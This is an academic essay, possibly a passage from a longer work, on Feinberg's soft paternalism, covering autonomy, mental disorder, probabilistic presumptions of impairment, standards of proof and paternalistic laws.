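Ben-Moshe's internal standard is meant to assess a choice by the person's own values. A person's "true" self is her fairly stable core of values, and her "ideal" self is the same person with a fuller imagination or more coherent views. Ben-Moshe's main case is Mr R., a married man of forty-two paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days later, with no cognitive impairment, he asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had considered exactly this kind of accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request can say that Mr R. is mistaken by his own standard. Ben-Moshe thinks such a refusal is easiest to justify if Mr R. could come to recognise the mistake by deliberating. If he talks the matter through over an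 extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

Ben-Moshe finds the misinformed Roe a simple case because the drug would defeat Roe's own aims. The other two versions depend on his biography. If Roe wants to be injured but has always looked after himself and still plans to walk his daughter down the aisle in spring, he is choosing against his own values. He is not doing so if he has wanted this injury since his youth and has arranged his life around it. Similarly, a lifelong hedonist may take his risks, but a cautious accountant who only recently became a hedonist should expect to be questioned first.

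This goes further than Feinberg did. Ben-Moshe admits that Mr R. has none of the defects on Feinberg's list, and that overruling him is soft paternalism only on a "slightly expanded" conception of it. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann object to such expansions in *Governing [through] Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people can turn hard paternalism into soft paternalism "by just sliding" the scale of autonomy upwards. Philosophers have described autonomy as having a coherent life plan or critically examining all one's desires, but real people only approximate these ideals. If the right to run one's own life depended on meeting them, an exceptionally autonomous few would be guardians to everyone else. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann would set a low threshold of basic competence and treat anyone above it as fully autonomous, and therefore free to make unreasonable decisions. They reject rationality as a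 legal standard because a person's rationality can always be improved.

Feinberg's own theory of what is good for people raises another problem for internal standards. Arneson reads him as broadly a subjectivist, for whom a person's interests ultimately depend on what she wants for its own sake. If she wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, then doing so is good for her. For a subjectivist, saying that a choice betrays someone's real values is very close to saying that it is bad for her. A hard paternalist with the same theory would keep Mr R. on the ventilator for the same reason as the intern. Judging a choice by the chooser's ideal values avoids imposing other people's values on her, which matters a good deal, but it does not clearly give soft paternalists a test that is independent of her good. They would be safer appealing only to conflicts in what she thinks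 now. Mr R. might ask to die at once and also say that he values nothing more than seeing his son get married next year. His doctors could point out the conflict without deciding for him which wish should take priority.

### Mental disorder and hidden values

Freyenhagen and O'Shea argue that no neutral account of autonomy can deal with mental disorder. They call an account neutral if the only values and norms it builds into autonomy are those of the person being assessed. Defenders of neutral accounts agree that some disorders undermine autonomy, so they need a way to say which people are affected. Treating every mental disorder as incompatible with autonomy would not be neutral, because psychiatrists diagnose disorders with words like "excessive", "inappropriate" and "unrealistic", which they apply by standards that the patient may reject. It would also take decisions away from many people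 who can make them well.

The alternative is to test how each person decides. *Hidden Substance* describes two fictional patients based on real reports. Lucy has anorexia and her weight is critically low. She is usually lucid and does not actively wish to die, but she is more averse to gaining weight than to dying. Roger has schizophrenia and believes he is God. He accepts that people with diabetes should take medication, but reasons that an immortal being cannot have diabetes, so he refuses treatment. Freyenhagen and O'Shea think neither patient is autonomous in these decisions, and they consider four neutral tests that might explain why.

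The first test is whether the decision comes from manifestly inconsistent desires or beliefs. It does not rule out either patient's decision, since both patients are, if anything, "models of consistency". The second is whether the decision expresses an enduring identity. Lucy's does, because thinness and control have become part of who she takes herself to be. She might also pass Christman's test, which concerns the origins of a desire. If she learned in therapy that her drive to be thin began as a reaction to overbearing parents, she might respond with indifference or even gratitude. Frankfurt's account does not rule out her decision either, since she resembles the addict who is content with his addiction. Ayob (2019) raises a related difficulty about psychosis in *Delusions and Personal Autonomy*, arguing that we cannot assume people will disavow, once they are well, the values and experiences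 that guided them when they were ill.

The last test is compulsion, which looks the most promising because Lucy may be unable to bring herself to eat. Freyenhagen and O'Shea counter with the words that legend gives to Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other". If Luther really could not have renounced his writings, that seems to make his stand more his own. A gay man may likewise feel compelled to refuse a "treatment" for homosexuality, and this casts no doubt on his capacity to decide. Anyone who counts compulsion against Lucy but not against Luther must be relying on something besides compulsion.

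A defender of neutrality can reply that Lucy and Roger are autonomous after all, even if that sounds odd. Freyenhagen and O'Shea acknowledge that they rely mainly on intuitions about such cases, so anyone who doesn't share them can reject the conclusion. They answer that even Mill confined his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and whether Lucy and Roger meet that condition is what is in doubt. They add that putting liberty above everything except preventing harm to others is not neutral, since some people think human dignity can take precedence. This may well be true, but it concerns the reasons for adopting soft paternalism. A society could adopt a test of voluntariness for highly partisan reasons, and an official could still apply it without any opinion about what is good for the person being assessed.

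### Norms of reasoning and views of a person's good

Roger is much less of a problem for Feinberg than for the neutral accounts, because he is wrong about material facts: he has diabetes and he is not God. Feinberg never required that a belief be mistaken by the patient's own standards of evidence. *Hidden Substance* counts any requirement of true belief as an external norm, so Feinberg's test was never neutral in that sense. But an official can apply it to Roger without judging whether treatment is worth having. If Roger accepted that he is mortal and ill and still did not want the medicine, the true-belief requirement would give her no reason to stop him.

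Some norms are probably unavoidable. Freyenhagen argues that every account of autonomy needs them, because a person can fall short in the ability to reflect critically, and falling short implies a standard. Even consistency is open to dispute as a norm. A man who really ought to look after his ailing mother, and really ought to join the resistance, has inconsistent commitments but isn't reasoning badly. Freyenhagen also rejects the reply that these norms are only epistemic, about evidence and belief, and not ethical, because reasonable people disagree about evidence too, and about where the ethical begins.

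These are strong points against his actual target, the liberal who promises that the state will rely only on what all reasonable citizens can accept. But the collapse objection succeeds only if the test for voluntariness relies on a view of the chooser's good, and a norm can be controversial without relying on one. Officials who want to separate Roger's delusion from a Jehovah's Witness's belief about blood will need a rule about evidence or about religion, and people will argue over it. That argument will not be about whether a long life is better for the Witness than a faithful one, unless the officials have let their answer to that question decide which beliefs to call delusions.

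An observer can roughly check whether she is judging the choice itself by replacing the thing chosen with something she admires, while keeping the danger and the way the person chose the same. If she changes her mind about whether the choice was voluntary, she was judging the thing chosen. The gambler's inference about red and black is just as bad if he plans to give his winnings to a children's hospital, and someone too panicked to hear a warning still hasn't heard it if his goal is admirable. But if Lucy were acting for the sake of conscience, as Luther did, rather than thinness, many people who said she was not choosing freely would say she was.

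Lucy's case raises two problems, one about her beliefs and one about her values. As Freyenhagen and O'Shea describe her, she feels too fat at a weight that may soon kill her, and doubts that she is as ill as the doctors say. She is wrong at least about how ill she is, and Feinberg could stop her on that ground. Suppose she then accepts everything the doctors tell her and still prefers death to gaining weight. A patient in an interview study that Freyenhagen and O'Shea cite expressed a similar preference: "I wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin". Lucy now looks much like the Roe who would trade his life for pleasure. Each knows the facts, endorses the desire and ranks something above survival. Two creators of a clinical tool for assessing competence, whom Freyenhagen and O'Shea quote, say that valuing thinness to this degree involves "a considerable distortion of reality".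 But once Lucy has accepted the prognosis, she is left with a value that nearly everyone else finds terrible.

Defenders of substantive autonomy would say openly that the problem is what Lucy values. Paul Benson holds that an autonomous person's abilities must connect in the right way with "what is really valuable or reasonable" for her, and Susan Wolf requires an ability to understand and appreciate the world as it is, including its values. Freyenhagen and O'Shea favour an account like Benson's because it concerns a person's abilities and not her individual decisions. Someone whose evaluative abilities are sound can still make an unwise choice autonomously, so "not voluntary enough" does not mean "unwise". But to decide whether Lucy's abilities are sound, we have to decide whether thinness is worth dying for. If a soft paternalist relies only on norms of reasoning, has checked the facts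 and finds nothing else wrong, she must let Lucy refuse food. If she insists on feeding Lucy because no one could sanely value thinness that much, she is giving a reason that a hard paternalist would accept.

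## Treating an unusual choice as evidence of an impaired one

A soft paternalist who has only just met Lucy might make the weaker claim that hardly anyone who would rather die than gain weight is choosing freely, so doctors should look into Lucy's choice before they respect it. This treats the strangeness of the choice as evidence about the chooser, without making it part of what "not voluntary enough" means. Feinberg relied on this kind of evidence in some of his most important cases. Whether he was entitled to it depends on how much we can infer about a person from an unusual choice, and on how sure officials must be before they intervene.

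### The man with the axe

Feinberg began with people who are drunk or upset. A drunk man might have behaved the same way sober, and usually nobody can find out. But if his behaviour is "patently self-damaging" and of a kind that most calm and normal people avoid, Feinberg thought we have strong grounds, "if only of a statistical sort", for inferring that he would have behaved differently sober. He thought these grounds justify interference.

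He applied the same reasoning to a man we know almost nothing about. A policeman sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may use force to stop him, because he may presume that no one could voluntarily choose to do that.

Feinberg accepted that the presumption could have exceptions, since for any kind of action there may be some calm, competent and informed adult who would choose it. But he thought that once someone has stopped Doe, the law should not let him go ahead until evidence has "completely overridden" the presumption. Doe has to show an official tribunal that he is calm, competent and free, and still wants to lose the hand. Feinberg wondered whether this was too much to ask of Doe himself, and settled for evidence "from some source or other", which the tribunal could gather through its own investigation or the usual court procedures. The stronger the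 presumption, the stricter the standards of evidence should be. A wish to commit suicide always triggers the presumption, though in some cases people can rebut it.

A presumption of this sort combines a claim about probability with a separate rule about who has the burden of proof. For example, a juror may think a defendant is probably guilty and still have to acquit him, because the burden is on the prosecution. Feinberg put the burden on the person who wants to be left alone, presumably because Doe can still cut off his hand later if he is stopped now, but can't get it back once he has done it.

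The ninth note to Feinberg's 1971 essay seems to conflict with all this. In it, Feinberg compared unreasonable desires with the unreasonable doctrines of great philosophers and concluded that particular unreasonableness "can hardly be strong evidence of general irrationality". That raises the question of why the policeman may hold Doe. The tension is easier to see in *Harm to Self*, where Feinberg moved the note into the main text, three pages after a revised version of his rule about risk. In 1971 the state could act on a risk only if it was extreme and manifestly unreasonable. The 1986 version adds "to the point of suggesting impaired rationality", so some unreasonable choices apparently are evidence of irrationality.

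The two claims are compatible, since "general irrationality" is a lasting condition of a person and the presumption concerns one choice. A generally rational man who has not slept for three days after terrible news may be about to do something he would never otherwise do. *Harm to Self* also separates irrational choices from unreasonable ones. In Feinberg's sense, someone chooses irrationally when he goes badly wrong by his own standards, for example because his means do not suit his ends or he is acting on a grotesque delusion. When we call a choice unreasonable, we mean that he has weighed the values at stake in a way that we would not. Feinberg's examples are the thousands of people who think it isn't worth the inconvenience to fasten a seat belt, or to give up cigarettes to reduce the risk of lung cancer. He found these judgments unreasonable, "with all due respect", but thought the people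 who made them were eminently rational.

This distinction helps the policeman only if he can tell which kind of choice he is looking at. Feinberg never suggested that the man who chops off his left hand because he dislikes the sight of it was deranged, but a policeman watching from across the street could not tell that man from Doe.

### Unusual, unwise and unfamiliar choices

Feinberg applied the presumption to the Roe who wants to be injured, because his choice was "so odd". "Odd" can mean unusual (few people make the choice), unwise (an observer judges it bad for the chooser) or unfamiliar (the observer has not come across it before). A choice can be one of these without being the others. Smoking was unwise, in Feinberg's opinion, but very common. Few people spend ten years compiling a dictionary of a dead language, but it may be an excellent use of their time. A month of fasting from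 dawn to sunset is unfamiliar to some doctors but an ordinary part of the year for many of their patients.

Feinberg's presumption applies to choices that are both unusual and unwise, so it does not cover smoking, which is too common. But the first person in a town to take up smoking would have to rebut the presumption and the thousandth would not, though both take the same risk for the same pleasure. Feinberg could reply that evidence always depends on background facts, and that once many normal people do something, we learn little about a person from seeing him do it. The reply is correct, but it means that people with common bad habits get the most protection from interference.

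An observer's unfamiliarity with a choice is no evidence about the chooser, but it can distort the observer's estimate of him. *Harm to Self* describes well how this happens. When someone takes a risk that would be foolish given our goals, we tend to project our goals, or at least our ranking of them, onto him, because we are "literally incapable of believing" that his could be so different. We then look to clouded judgement for an explanation. Feinberg thought that if we find no clouded judgement, coercion or other defect, we should conclude that the goal really is worth that much to him. We may still call his conduct unreasonable, but then we are only preferring our own judgement of what is worthwhile to his. Experiments on judgements of voluntariness can help to settle how often people project their goals in this way.

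Even a truly unusual choice may not be good evidence of impairment. Most calm and normal people would never keep bees, but a beekeeper's hobby is no reason to doubt her sanity. The probability that someone who makes a given choice is impaired depends on how much more common that choice is among impaired people than among others, and on how many people are impaired in the first place.

### How much a request shows

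Here is an example, in which all the figures are invented. In a population of 100,000 people, 2% are impaired, meaning that their choices are not voluntary enough. Some people ask a doctor for drug X. Of the impaired people 10% make this request, and of the others only 0.5% do. That gives 200 requests from the 2,000 impaired people and 490 from the 98,000 others. If all a doctor knows about someone is that he has made the request, the probability that he is impaired is

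(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 200/690, or about 29%.

Both of Feinberg's claims look sensible in this example. The request is twenty times as common among impaired people as among others, and it raises the probability of impairment from 2% to 29%, which is a good reason to look more closely. But it is not strong evidence of impairment. Although 99.5% of unimpaired people never make the request, 71% of the people who do make it are unimpaired, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them by saying "no normal person would ask for that."

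Suppose the doctor now gives an independent check to everyone who asks for the drug, perhaps testing attention, memory and understanding of what the drug does. The check detects 80% of impaired people and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Whole population | Ask for the drug | Ask and fail the check | Ask and pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Not impaired | 98,000 | 490 | 49 | 441 |
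| Share impaired | 2% | 29% | 77% | 8% |

The check is much more informative than the request alone, but it does not rule out impairment. A woman who passes is still about four times as likely to be impaired as someone chosen at random, so a doctor who knows the figures has some reason to remain a little worried about her.

Feinberg wrote that "we know" that the overwhelming majority of choices to injure oneself for the sake of the injury are not fully voluntary. Knowing this requires studying people who made such choices and judging which of them chose voluntarily, using evidence other than the choice itself. If psychiatrists counted everyone who wanted to be injured as impaired, the claim would be true by definition and could not serve as evidence of impairment.

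Experience can also mislead people who are careful about this. A hospital psychiatrist might meet all 200 of the impaired people who want drug X but only 49 of the 490 others who want it, because the rest have no reason to see a psychiatrist. She could truthfully report that about 80% of the people she has met who want the drug are impaired, but that figure would greatly overstate the chance that the next person who asks for it at a pharmacy is impaired.

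### Counting the oddness twice

The step from 29% to 77% is justified only if people who want the drug are as likely to fail the check as people who don't, both among the impaired and among the unimpaired. This may be roughly true if the doctor asks the patient what day it is and what the drug will do to his liver. Suppose instead she asks whether he has a good reason for wanting the drug, and she accepts no reason for wanting to be injured as good. Then all 690 people fail, and the share of impaired people among those who fail is still 29%. But if the doctor believes that her check wrongly flags only 10% of unimpaired people, she will put the share at 77%.

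Most bad checks are less extreme. Suppose the check wrongly flags 10% of unimpaired people in general but 60% of those who want drug X, because their attitude to being injured counts against them. Then 294 unimpaired people fail along with 160 impaired ones, and the true probability of impairment for someone who fails is 35%. The doctor still reports 77%, because she relies on the error rate printed in the manual, which is correct for most patients but badly wrong for those with unusual wishes, the only people she is checking. To find out whether a check works for this purpose, researchers would have to test it on people who want the unusual thing and are known from other evidence to be unimpaired. If no independent check is available, as when a pharmacist takes an anonymous telephone call or a chatbot receives a single message, the probability stays at 29%.

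A person's history can also help show whether an unusual choice is an impaired one. When someone who has always been impulsive or reckless does something reckless, we say "that is just what he would do". Feinberg thought that we may then have no reason to deny that he acted voluntarily. He quoted with approval a passage in which Arneson imagines the authorities forcing adult education on a hillbilly who is proud of being one, and using compulsory psychotherapy to rid Heathcliff of his passion for Catherine. Each man has put "an irrational quirk" at the centre of his personality. Someone who had met Heathcliff only once might take his passion for a temporary derangement, but would be less inclined to after learning how long he had had it, even if they still thought it a bad passion to have.

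Shafer-Landau (2005) wrote in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Feinberg's case against paternalism had once persuaded him, but that he was now less sure. This made him uneasy because he had strong liberal instincts. Would-be amputees, who want to lose a healthy limb, are a hard case for people with such instincts.

Suppose a man has wanted to lose his left leg since he was a child. He is calm, has a job and friends, and can accurately describe the operation and life with an artificial leg. His request triggers Feinberg's presumption about as strongly as any request could. The surgeon's involvement makes no difference in principle, because Feinberg held that what another person does to me with my consent belongs in the same moral category as what I do to myself. One of his examples is a man who hires a surgeon to amputate a hand he finds offensive.

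So officials may delay the man while they check whether his choice is voluntary. Suppose he passes every check, and the only thing still counting against him is that he wants to lose a healthy leg. A psychiatrist might call this desire a disorder, but if her only ground is the desire itself, she has added no evidence that his choice is impaired. She would have new evidence if she found that he falsely believes the leg belongs to somebody else, since Feinberg's condition about mistakes of fact would then apply. If she finds nothing like this, a soft paternalist has to let him look for a willing surgeon, but doesn't have to make any surgeon agree. Many people would still want to forbid the operation. They may be right, but their reason is that losing a leg is too bad for him to be allowed to choose it, which is a hard paternalist's reason.

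### How sure officials must be

Even an accurate probability doesn't tell officials what to do. They can make two mistakes, stopping a voluntary choice or leaving an impaired one alone. Let *W* be the wrong of stopping a voluntary choice, *L* the cost of leaving an impaired choice alone, and *p* the probability that the person is impaired. If the officials leave her alone, the expected cost is *pL*. If they stop her, it is (1 − *p*)*W*. Stopping her is the better option when

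*pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which is to say when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the bar for interference, and it falls as *L* rises. Take the woman who asked for drug X and passed the check, so that *p* is 8%, and let *W* be 1. If *L* is 9, the bar is 10% and the officials leave her alone. If *L* is 19, the bar is 5% and they stop her, even though nothing about her has changed. The decision changes when *L* passes 11.5.

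The U.S. Supreme Court had to set such a threshold in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington had a long history of confinement for mental and emotional disorders. After the police arrested him for threatening his mother, she asked a Texas court to commit him to a state mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous to himself or others. His lawyers argued that the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Texas Supreme Court thought that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

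The U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence. It described a standard of proof as a way of allocating the risk of error. In an ordinary dispute about money, the parties share that risk roughly equally, which corresponds to *W* = *L* and a bar of 50%. The Court held that someone facing indefinite confinement should not have to share it equally, because a mistake could harm him far more than it could harm the state. But it saw reasons not to go as high as the criminal standard. Doctors, family and friends would have chances to correct a wrongful commitment later. Releasing someone who is ill also harms him, and psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

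The Court gave no percentage. If "clear and convincing" meant 75%, *W* would be three times *L*, and in the invented example officials could stop only the people who failed the check. This ratio doesn't apply directly to Roe, since indefinite confinement is much worse than a refused prescription, and the Texas law was partly meant to protect other people. But the Court's standard does show that a legal system can require a probability above 50% even when it takes seriously the danger of leaving ill people untreated.

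The judges also observed that everyone sometimes behaves in a way that others might mistake for a symptom, and they feared that a jury might commit someone because of "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". They wanted evidence of something more serious than "idiosyncratic behavior", and hoped that a heavier burden of proof would impress this on juries. It may well do so, but it offers little protection to a person whose examiner has counted the unusual behaviour twice, because the examiner's mistaken figure of 77% is still above a threshold of 75%.

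A short delay wrongs people much less than a final refusal, so the bar for it can be much lower. Suppose an overnight wait would wrong the woman by only 0.1 if her choice is voluntary, and would give her enough time to come to her senses if it is not. With *L* at 9, the bar is 0.1/9.1, or about 1%. This helps to explain why the policeman may grab John Doe when he knows so little about him. It also means that officials may keep the woman waiting after she has passed the check, since her 8% is well above 1%. If they applied the same figures every morning, they might never let her have the drug, even if they never found her impaired. To avoid this, they would have to add up the wrong done by each night, so that *W* grows with each delay.

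### The rising standard of "enough"

The formula sets how sure officials must be that a choice is not voluntary enough, while Feinberg's rising standard sets how voluntary the choice has to be. On Feinberg's view, the formula cannot replace the standard. Suppose that a breath test tells us exactly how drunk a man is. Little uncertainty remains, but Feinberg would still let him have the haircut and not the amputation. A soft paternalist who used the formula alone would require the same level of voluntariness for every choice, and a grave harm would only make officials more careful about mistakes. That would neatly answer the critic who says that Feinberg's standard balances a person's autonomy against her good, but it would depart from Feinberg's view.

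If a soft paternalist keeps both, the gravity of the harm affects her verdict at least twice. It raises *L*, which lowers the bar for interference, and it raises the level of voluntariness she requires, so that more people count as impaired. Suppose a stricter standard in the invented example counts 10% of the population as impaired instead of 2%, with the other rates unchanged. The probability of impairment given the request alone is then 69%. If the choice is unusual because it is so harmful, the harm affects the verdict a third time, as evidence of impairment. Each of these steps may be reasonable, but all three apply at once to someone with an unusual and very dangerous wish.

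Feinberg saw this danger, and *Harm to Self* gives up the standard of his "much criticized" 1971 essay, which he had modelled on Aristotle's "deliberate choice". Almost nothing people do would pass "so elevated a test". Officials could then interfere with most of people's dangerous choices, and in practice soft paternalists would treat people much as hard paternalists do. Feinberg wanted a standard between that one and Aristotle's definition of a voluntary act, which was much too weak because even an infant or a man in a towering rage can satisfy it.

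To show how high a standard of voluntariness could be, he described a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser must not be tired, nervous, rushed, in the grip of a strong mood or suffering from a headache, among other things. Few people could remember making such a choice. The requirements also conflict, since a little tiredness may help a nervous person think clearly. And if any false belief about the consequences made a choice less than voluntary, we could not say that anyone gambled voluntarily "until we learn that he has won".

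If soft paternalists adopted this model as their standard, everyone would count as impaired, *p* would always be 1, and officials could stop any dangerous choice. Arneson's warning that too high a standard trivialises soft paternalism applies here, because a right that protects only choices nobody makes would leave people no freer than hard paternalism does.

### Whose values set the cost

Officials who avoid all these mistakes still have to decide how large *L* is. The woman who passed the check gets drug X if they set it at 9 but not if they set it at 19, and they cannot determine which figure is right by gathering more evidence about her state of mind. The collapse objection is strongest here, because if they rely on their own view of how bad the harm would be, they are judging what is good for her.

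Using her own values would be better, but the officials can't simply ask her. If she says she doesn't mind the harm, her indifference may be a result of impairment. They could look at what she cared about before anyone had reason to suspect a problem, but the policeman who meets Doe for the first time doesn't have that information.

For strangers, officials might use what Feinberg called welfare interests, which Arneson describes as interests in things that people need for almost any plan of life, such as continued life, health, mental acuity, some property and security from attack. An official who sets *L* by what an impaired person would lose in these respects is not relying on his own taste in hobbies or religions. But Feinberg also held that someone with extremely idiosyncratic desires may have no real interest in some of these things, and people who make very unusual requests are more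 likely than most to have such desires. Welfare interests also don't supply a number. Nearly everyone's plans go better with two legs than with one, but we can't work out from this whether wrongly losing a leg is nine or nineteen times as bad as wrongly being refused an operation.

A similar question about *W* arises for anyone who, like Feinberg, refuses to weigh personal sovereignty against other values. If *W* were infinite, the bar would be 100%, and the policeman would have to let Doe swing the axe unless he was certain that Doe's choice was impaired. Feinberg let the policeman act on a presumption, so he had to accept some risk of wronging a voluntary chooser in order to save an impaired one. He could reply that this only trades off two kinds of mistake about whose choice it is, and does not subordinate anyone's autonomy to her good. That describes the risk fairly, but how much risk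 to accept still depends on how much good is at stake.

### When the probability is never zero

A soft paternalist has a good reply to the charge that *L* makes her a hard paternalist. In her calculation *L* counts only if the person is impaired. If *p* is zero, the expected cost of leaving someone alone is zero however terrible the outcome, so she never interferes. A hard paternalist also counts the loss to a person who chooses voluntarily. Call this loss *H*. He will interfere when

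*pL* + (1 − *p*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*W*.

When *p* is zero, he interferes if *H* is greater than *W*, so he may stop the Roe who would give his life for an hour's mild euphoria even if he is certain that Roe chose voluntarily.

The critic replies that *p* is never zero in practice. No check is perfect, so even the calmest and best-informed person has some probability of being impaired. If officials may set *L* as high as they like, they can always lower the threshold below that probability. For someone with only a 0.1% chance of being impaired, any *L* above 999 is enough, and some officials will think that figure modest when the harm is death. The soft paternalist's promise to respect fully voluntary choices would then never benefit anyone who wanted to do something deadly.

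The two views can still disagree about real people. Let *W* be 1 and *L* be 9 again, and suppose that a hard paternalist puts *H* at 0.5. He requires a probability of impairment of 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, before he intervenes, while the soft paternalist requires 10%. The woman who passed the check has an 8% probability of impairment, so the hard paternalist stops her and the soft paternalist does not.

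But a soft paternalist who sets *L* at 18 has a bar of 1/19, the same as the hard paternalist's 0.5/9.5, so the two officials will stop the same people. An official who says he cares only about impaired choices can therefore give weight to the losses of voluntary choosers by exaggerating *L*, and his decisions alone won't reveal it. One would have to ask him why he chose 18. If he uses 9 when an impaired person risks the same injury in an activity the official admires, and people would gain as much from either activity, he is not measuring what an impaired person stands to lose.

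A soft paternalist can guard against this by insisting that legislators or judges fix the bar for a whole class of cases before they know who will come before them, much as courts use one standard of proof for every commitment hearing. She can also refuse to let the bar fall below some minimum, whatever the harm. This departs from the formula, because she will sometimes leave people alone when the expected harm of doing so is greater than the expected wrong of stopping them. Someone who believes that people have a right to run their own lives has a reason to accept that, and a hard paternalist does not. With a minimum of 10%, the woman who passed the check can have drug X even if it is deadly, and about one in twelve of the people who get it this way will be impaired.

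## Laws defended as protecting people who do not really choose

Feinberg's panel could question Roe, but legislators can't question each of the thousands of people they write rules for. Many popular laws forbid people from taking risks that endanger only themselves, and make no exception for those who have thought the risk through. These laws look like hard paternalism, so their popularity makes them the obvious counterexamples to Feinberg's view. According to Arneson, Feinberg either argued that such a law was bad or defended it with a reason a soft paternalist could give. The reason might be that the law protects people who would otherwise run the risk without voluntarily choosing it, or that it protects somebody else.

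### Bright clothing in the hunting season

Suppose a law requires everyone who enters the woods during the hunting season to wear bright red, so that hunters don't mistake them for deer. Without the law, some people would put on a brown coat without thinking about hunters. They would not be choosing the risk of being shot in any real sense, so a soft paternalist may protect them. Other people know about the hunters and would wear brown anyway. The law restricts them too, but according to the defence that Arneson reports, this is a side effect of protecting the people who don't think about the risk. The law also spares taxpayers the hospital bills of injured walkers and hunters the misery of having shot someone by accident.

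Feinberg counts a law as hard paternalist only if nothing but hard paternalism could justify it. He therefore needs only one of these reasons to be good enough, and it doesn't matter which reason the legislators had in mind.

Taken alone, the argument from hospital bills would justify too many bans. Public hospitals also treat mountaineers and people who live on fried food, so if the cost of treatment were enough to justify a ban, hardly any choice would be self-regarding. The state can also recover its costs more directly by making people who take the risk buy insurance. *Harm and Helmets*, an article on motorcycle helmet laws, argues that social costs do not justify paternalistic safety rules, and that anyone defending such a rule should compare it with the alternatives. The hunters' distress is a better reason, because insurance would not remove it.

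Arneson then alters the case so that none of these reasons applies. Everybody knows about the hunting season and its dangers, so nobody wears brown thoughtlessly. The people who wear it are young adults who enjoy flamboyant risks, and the state makes them buy insurance that covers the cost of any injury. The hunters take reasonable care, but they have no sympathy for "these young fools" and are not troubled if they shoot one. Arneson still finds the law "obviously good and sensible policy". He thinks the harm to the imprudent walkers is enough to justify it, and that this harm was the salient feature of the case from the start.

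This does not refute Feinberg's defence of the ordinary law. Several reasons can each be enough to justify a law, and describing a case where one of them doesn't apply doesn't show that it was insufficient where it did. But in the altered case, anyone who would keep the law accepts hard paternalism, and Feinberg has to oppose the law.

It is less clear how far we should trust Arneson's reaction. The ordinary law seems sensible partly because most walkers lose nothing by obeying it, since they have no wish to look like a deer. The young adults in the altered case would lose the thrill they came for. They are in much the same position as the Roe who thinks his pleasure is worth the danger, and a reader still picturing an ordinary walker in a red jacket will underestimate how much they would lose.

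Arneson admits that he is unsure what "the rules of the game" are when soft paternalists discuss such examples. If the claim is that people have a right against paternalism that nothing can override, one clear counterexample refutes it, however far-fetched. If the question is which policies would work best in practice, invented cases are little help, because real laws have to be coarse-grained and officials may administer them badly. Feinberg said that he was writing principles for legislators, which suggests that he was asking the practical question. But he also said that autonomy always takes priority over a person's good, so he has to answer far-fetched cases too.

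### Pope's charge of stretching

Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, objects more broadly to Feinberg's position. On Pope's reading, Feinberg thinks hard paternalism is unnecessary because soft paternalism can offer a more palatable justification for every reasonable restriction on self-regarding conduct. Pope replies that this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" softpaternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalist.

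One of Pope's examples of paternalism comes from the law of negligence, where a person who knowingly accepts a danger often cannot sue over the resulting injury. The law limits this doctrine, for instance by denying it to defendants who broke a safety statute, and Pope calls paternalism the "operative (even if often unrecognized)" reason for limiting it. Many workers do not understand the dangers of an unguarded machine, or cannot afford to turn the job down, and a soft paternalist could defend the limits on that ground. But this defence does not fit a machinist with thirty years' experience who would happily give up her right to sue in return for higher pay. To say that she does not really choose either, we would have to stretch the notion of a voluntary choice.

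Pope also mentions restrictions on tobacco and on sugary, fatty foods. Soft paternalists can point to smokers who started as children, are addicted, or underestimate the danger. But many smokers know what they are doing, and Feinberg refused to ban cigarettes for that reason, so he did not stretch the idea of involuntary choice to cover them. Restrictions on food are harder to justify as soft paternalism. Hardly anyone thinks sugary, fatty foods are healthy, and nobody forces people to eat them. A legislator who says that people eat them involuntarily must be treating ordinary appetite or short-sightedness as a defect of voluntariness.

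Pope wants legislators who rely on hard paternalism to say so, so that other people can criticise and debate their reason. The reason they give makes a practical difference. Suppose they limit the size of soft drinks and say that they are protecting people who do not know how much sugar the drinks contain. We can ask whether a label would do instead, and we can expect them to repeal the limit once everyone knows. If they actually think obesity is bad enough to justify overriding informed choices, we should debate how bad it is and whether they have the right to decide. Pope adds that confusing the two kinds of paternalism leads writers to apply the wrong tests. They may endorse a hard paternalist policy because they think it is soft, or dismiss a soft one because they think it is hard.

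Politicians have an obvious motive for not calling their policies paternalistic. INSPQ, Quebec's public health institute, cites Wendy Parmet's observation that the label "paternalist" is a formidable political weapon even against policies that are not paternalistic. This explains why a health minister would rather talk about hospital budgets or misleading advertisements, which may not be her real reasons for supporting a policy.

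The charge of dishonesty fits such a minister better than it fits Feinberg, who was asking whether a good justification exists, not reporting anybody's motives. He also doesn't stretch the notion of voluntariness in the hunting case, since someone who never thought about hunters has not chosen to risk being shot. Pope's suspicion is more plausible if it is about how few such people there might be. If the law restricts everyone and only a handful of walkers are thoughtless, protecting them begins to look like an excuse.

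### How many people the law has to protect

Feinberg's best reply is that nearly every law burdens some people it was not meant for. A speed limit slows excellent drivers as well as bad ones. If legislators may impose such burdens to prevent harm to others, it seems they may also impose them to protect people from risks they have not voluntarily chosen.

The formula for individual cases can help estimate how many such people there must be. *W* is now the wrong done to each voluntary chooser whom the law restricts, *L* is the loss it prevents for each non-voluntary chooser, and *p* is the proportion of affected people who are non-voluntary choosers. The threshold for *p* is still *W*/(*W* + *L*).

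Suppose 10,000 people would wear brown in the woods if the law allowed it, and red clothing would prevent one shooting for every 2,000 of them. Let *W*, the wrong of making a voluntary chooser wear red, be 1, and let a shooting be 10,000 times as bad. Then *L* is 10,000/2,000, or 5, and the bar is 1/6, so at least 1,667 of the 10,000 would have to be thoughtless. For Arneson's young adults, who would lose the point of their outing, *W* might be 20. If everyone who wore brown voluntarily were like them, the bar would rise to 80%.

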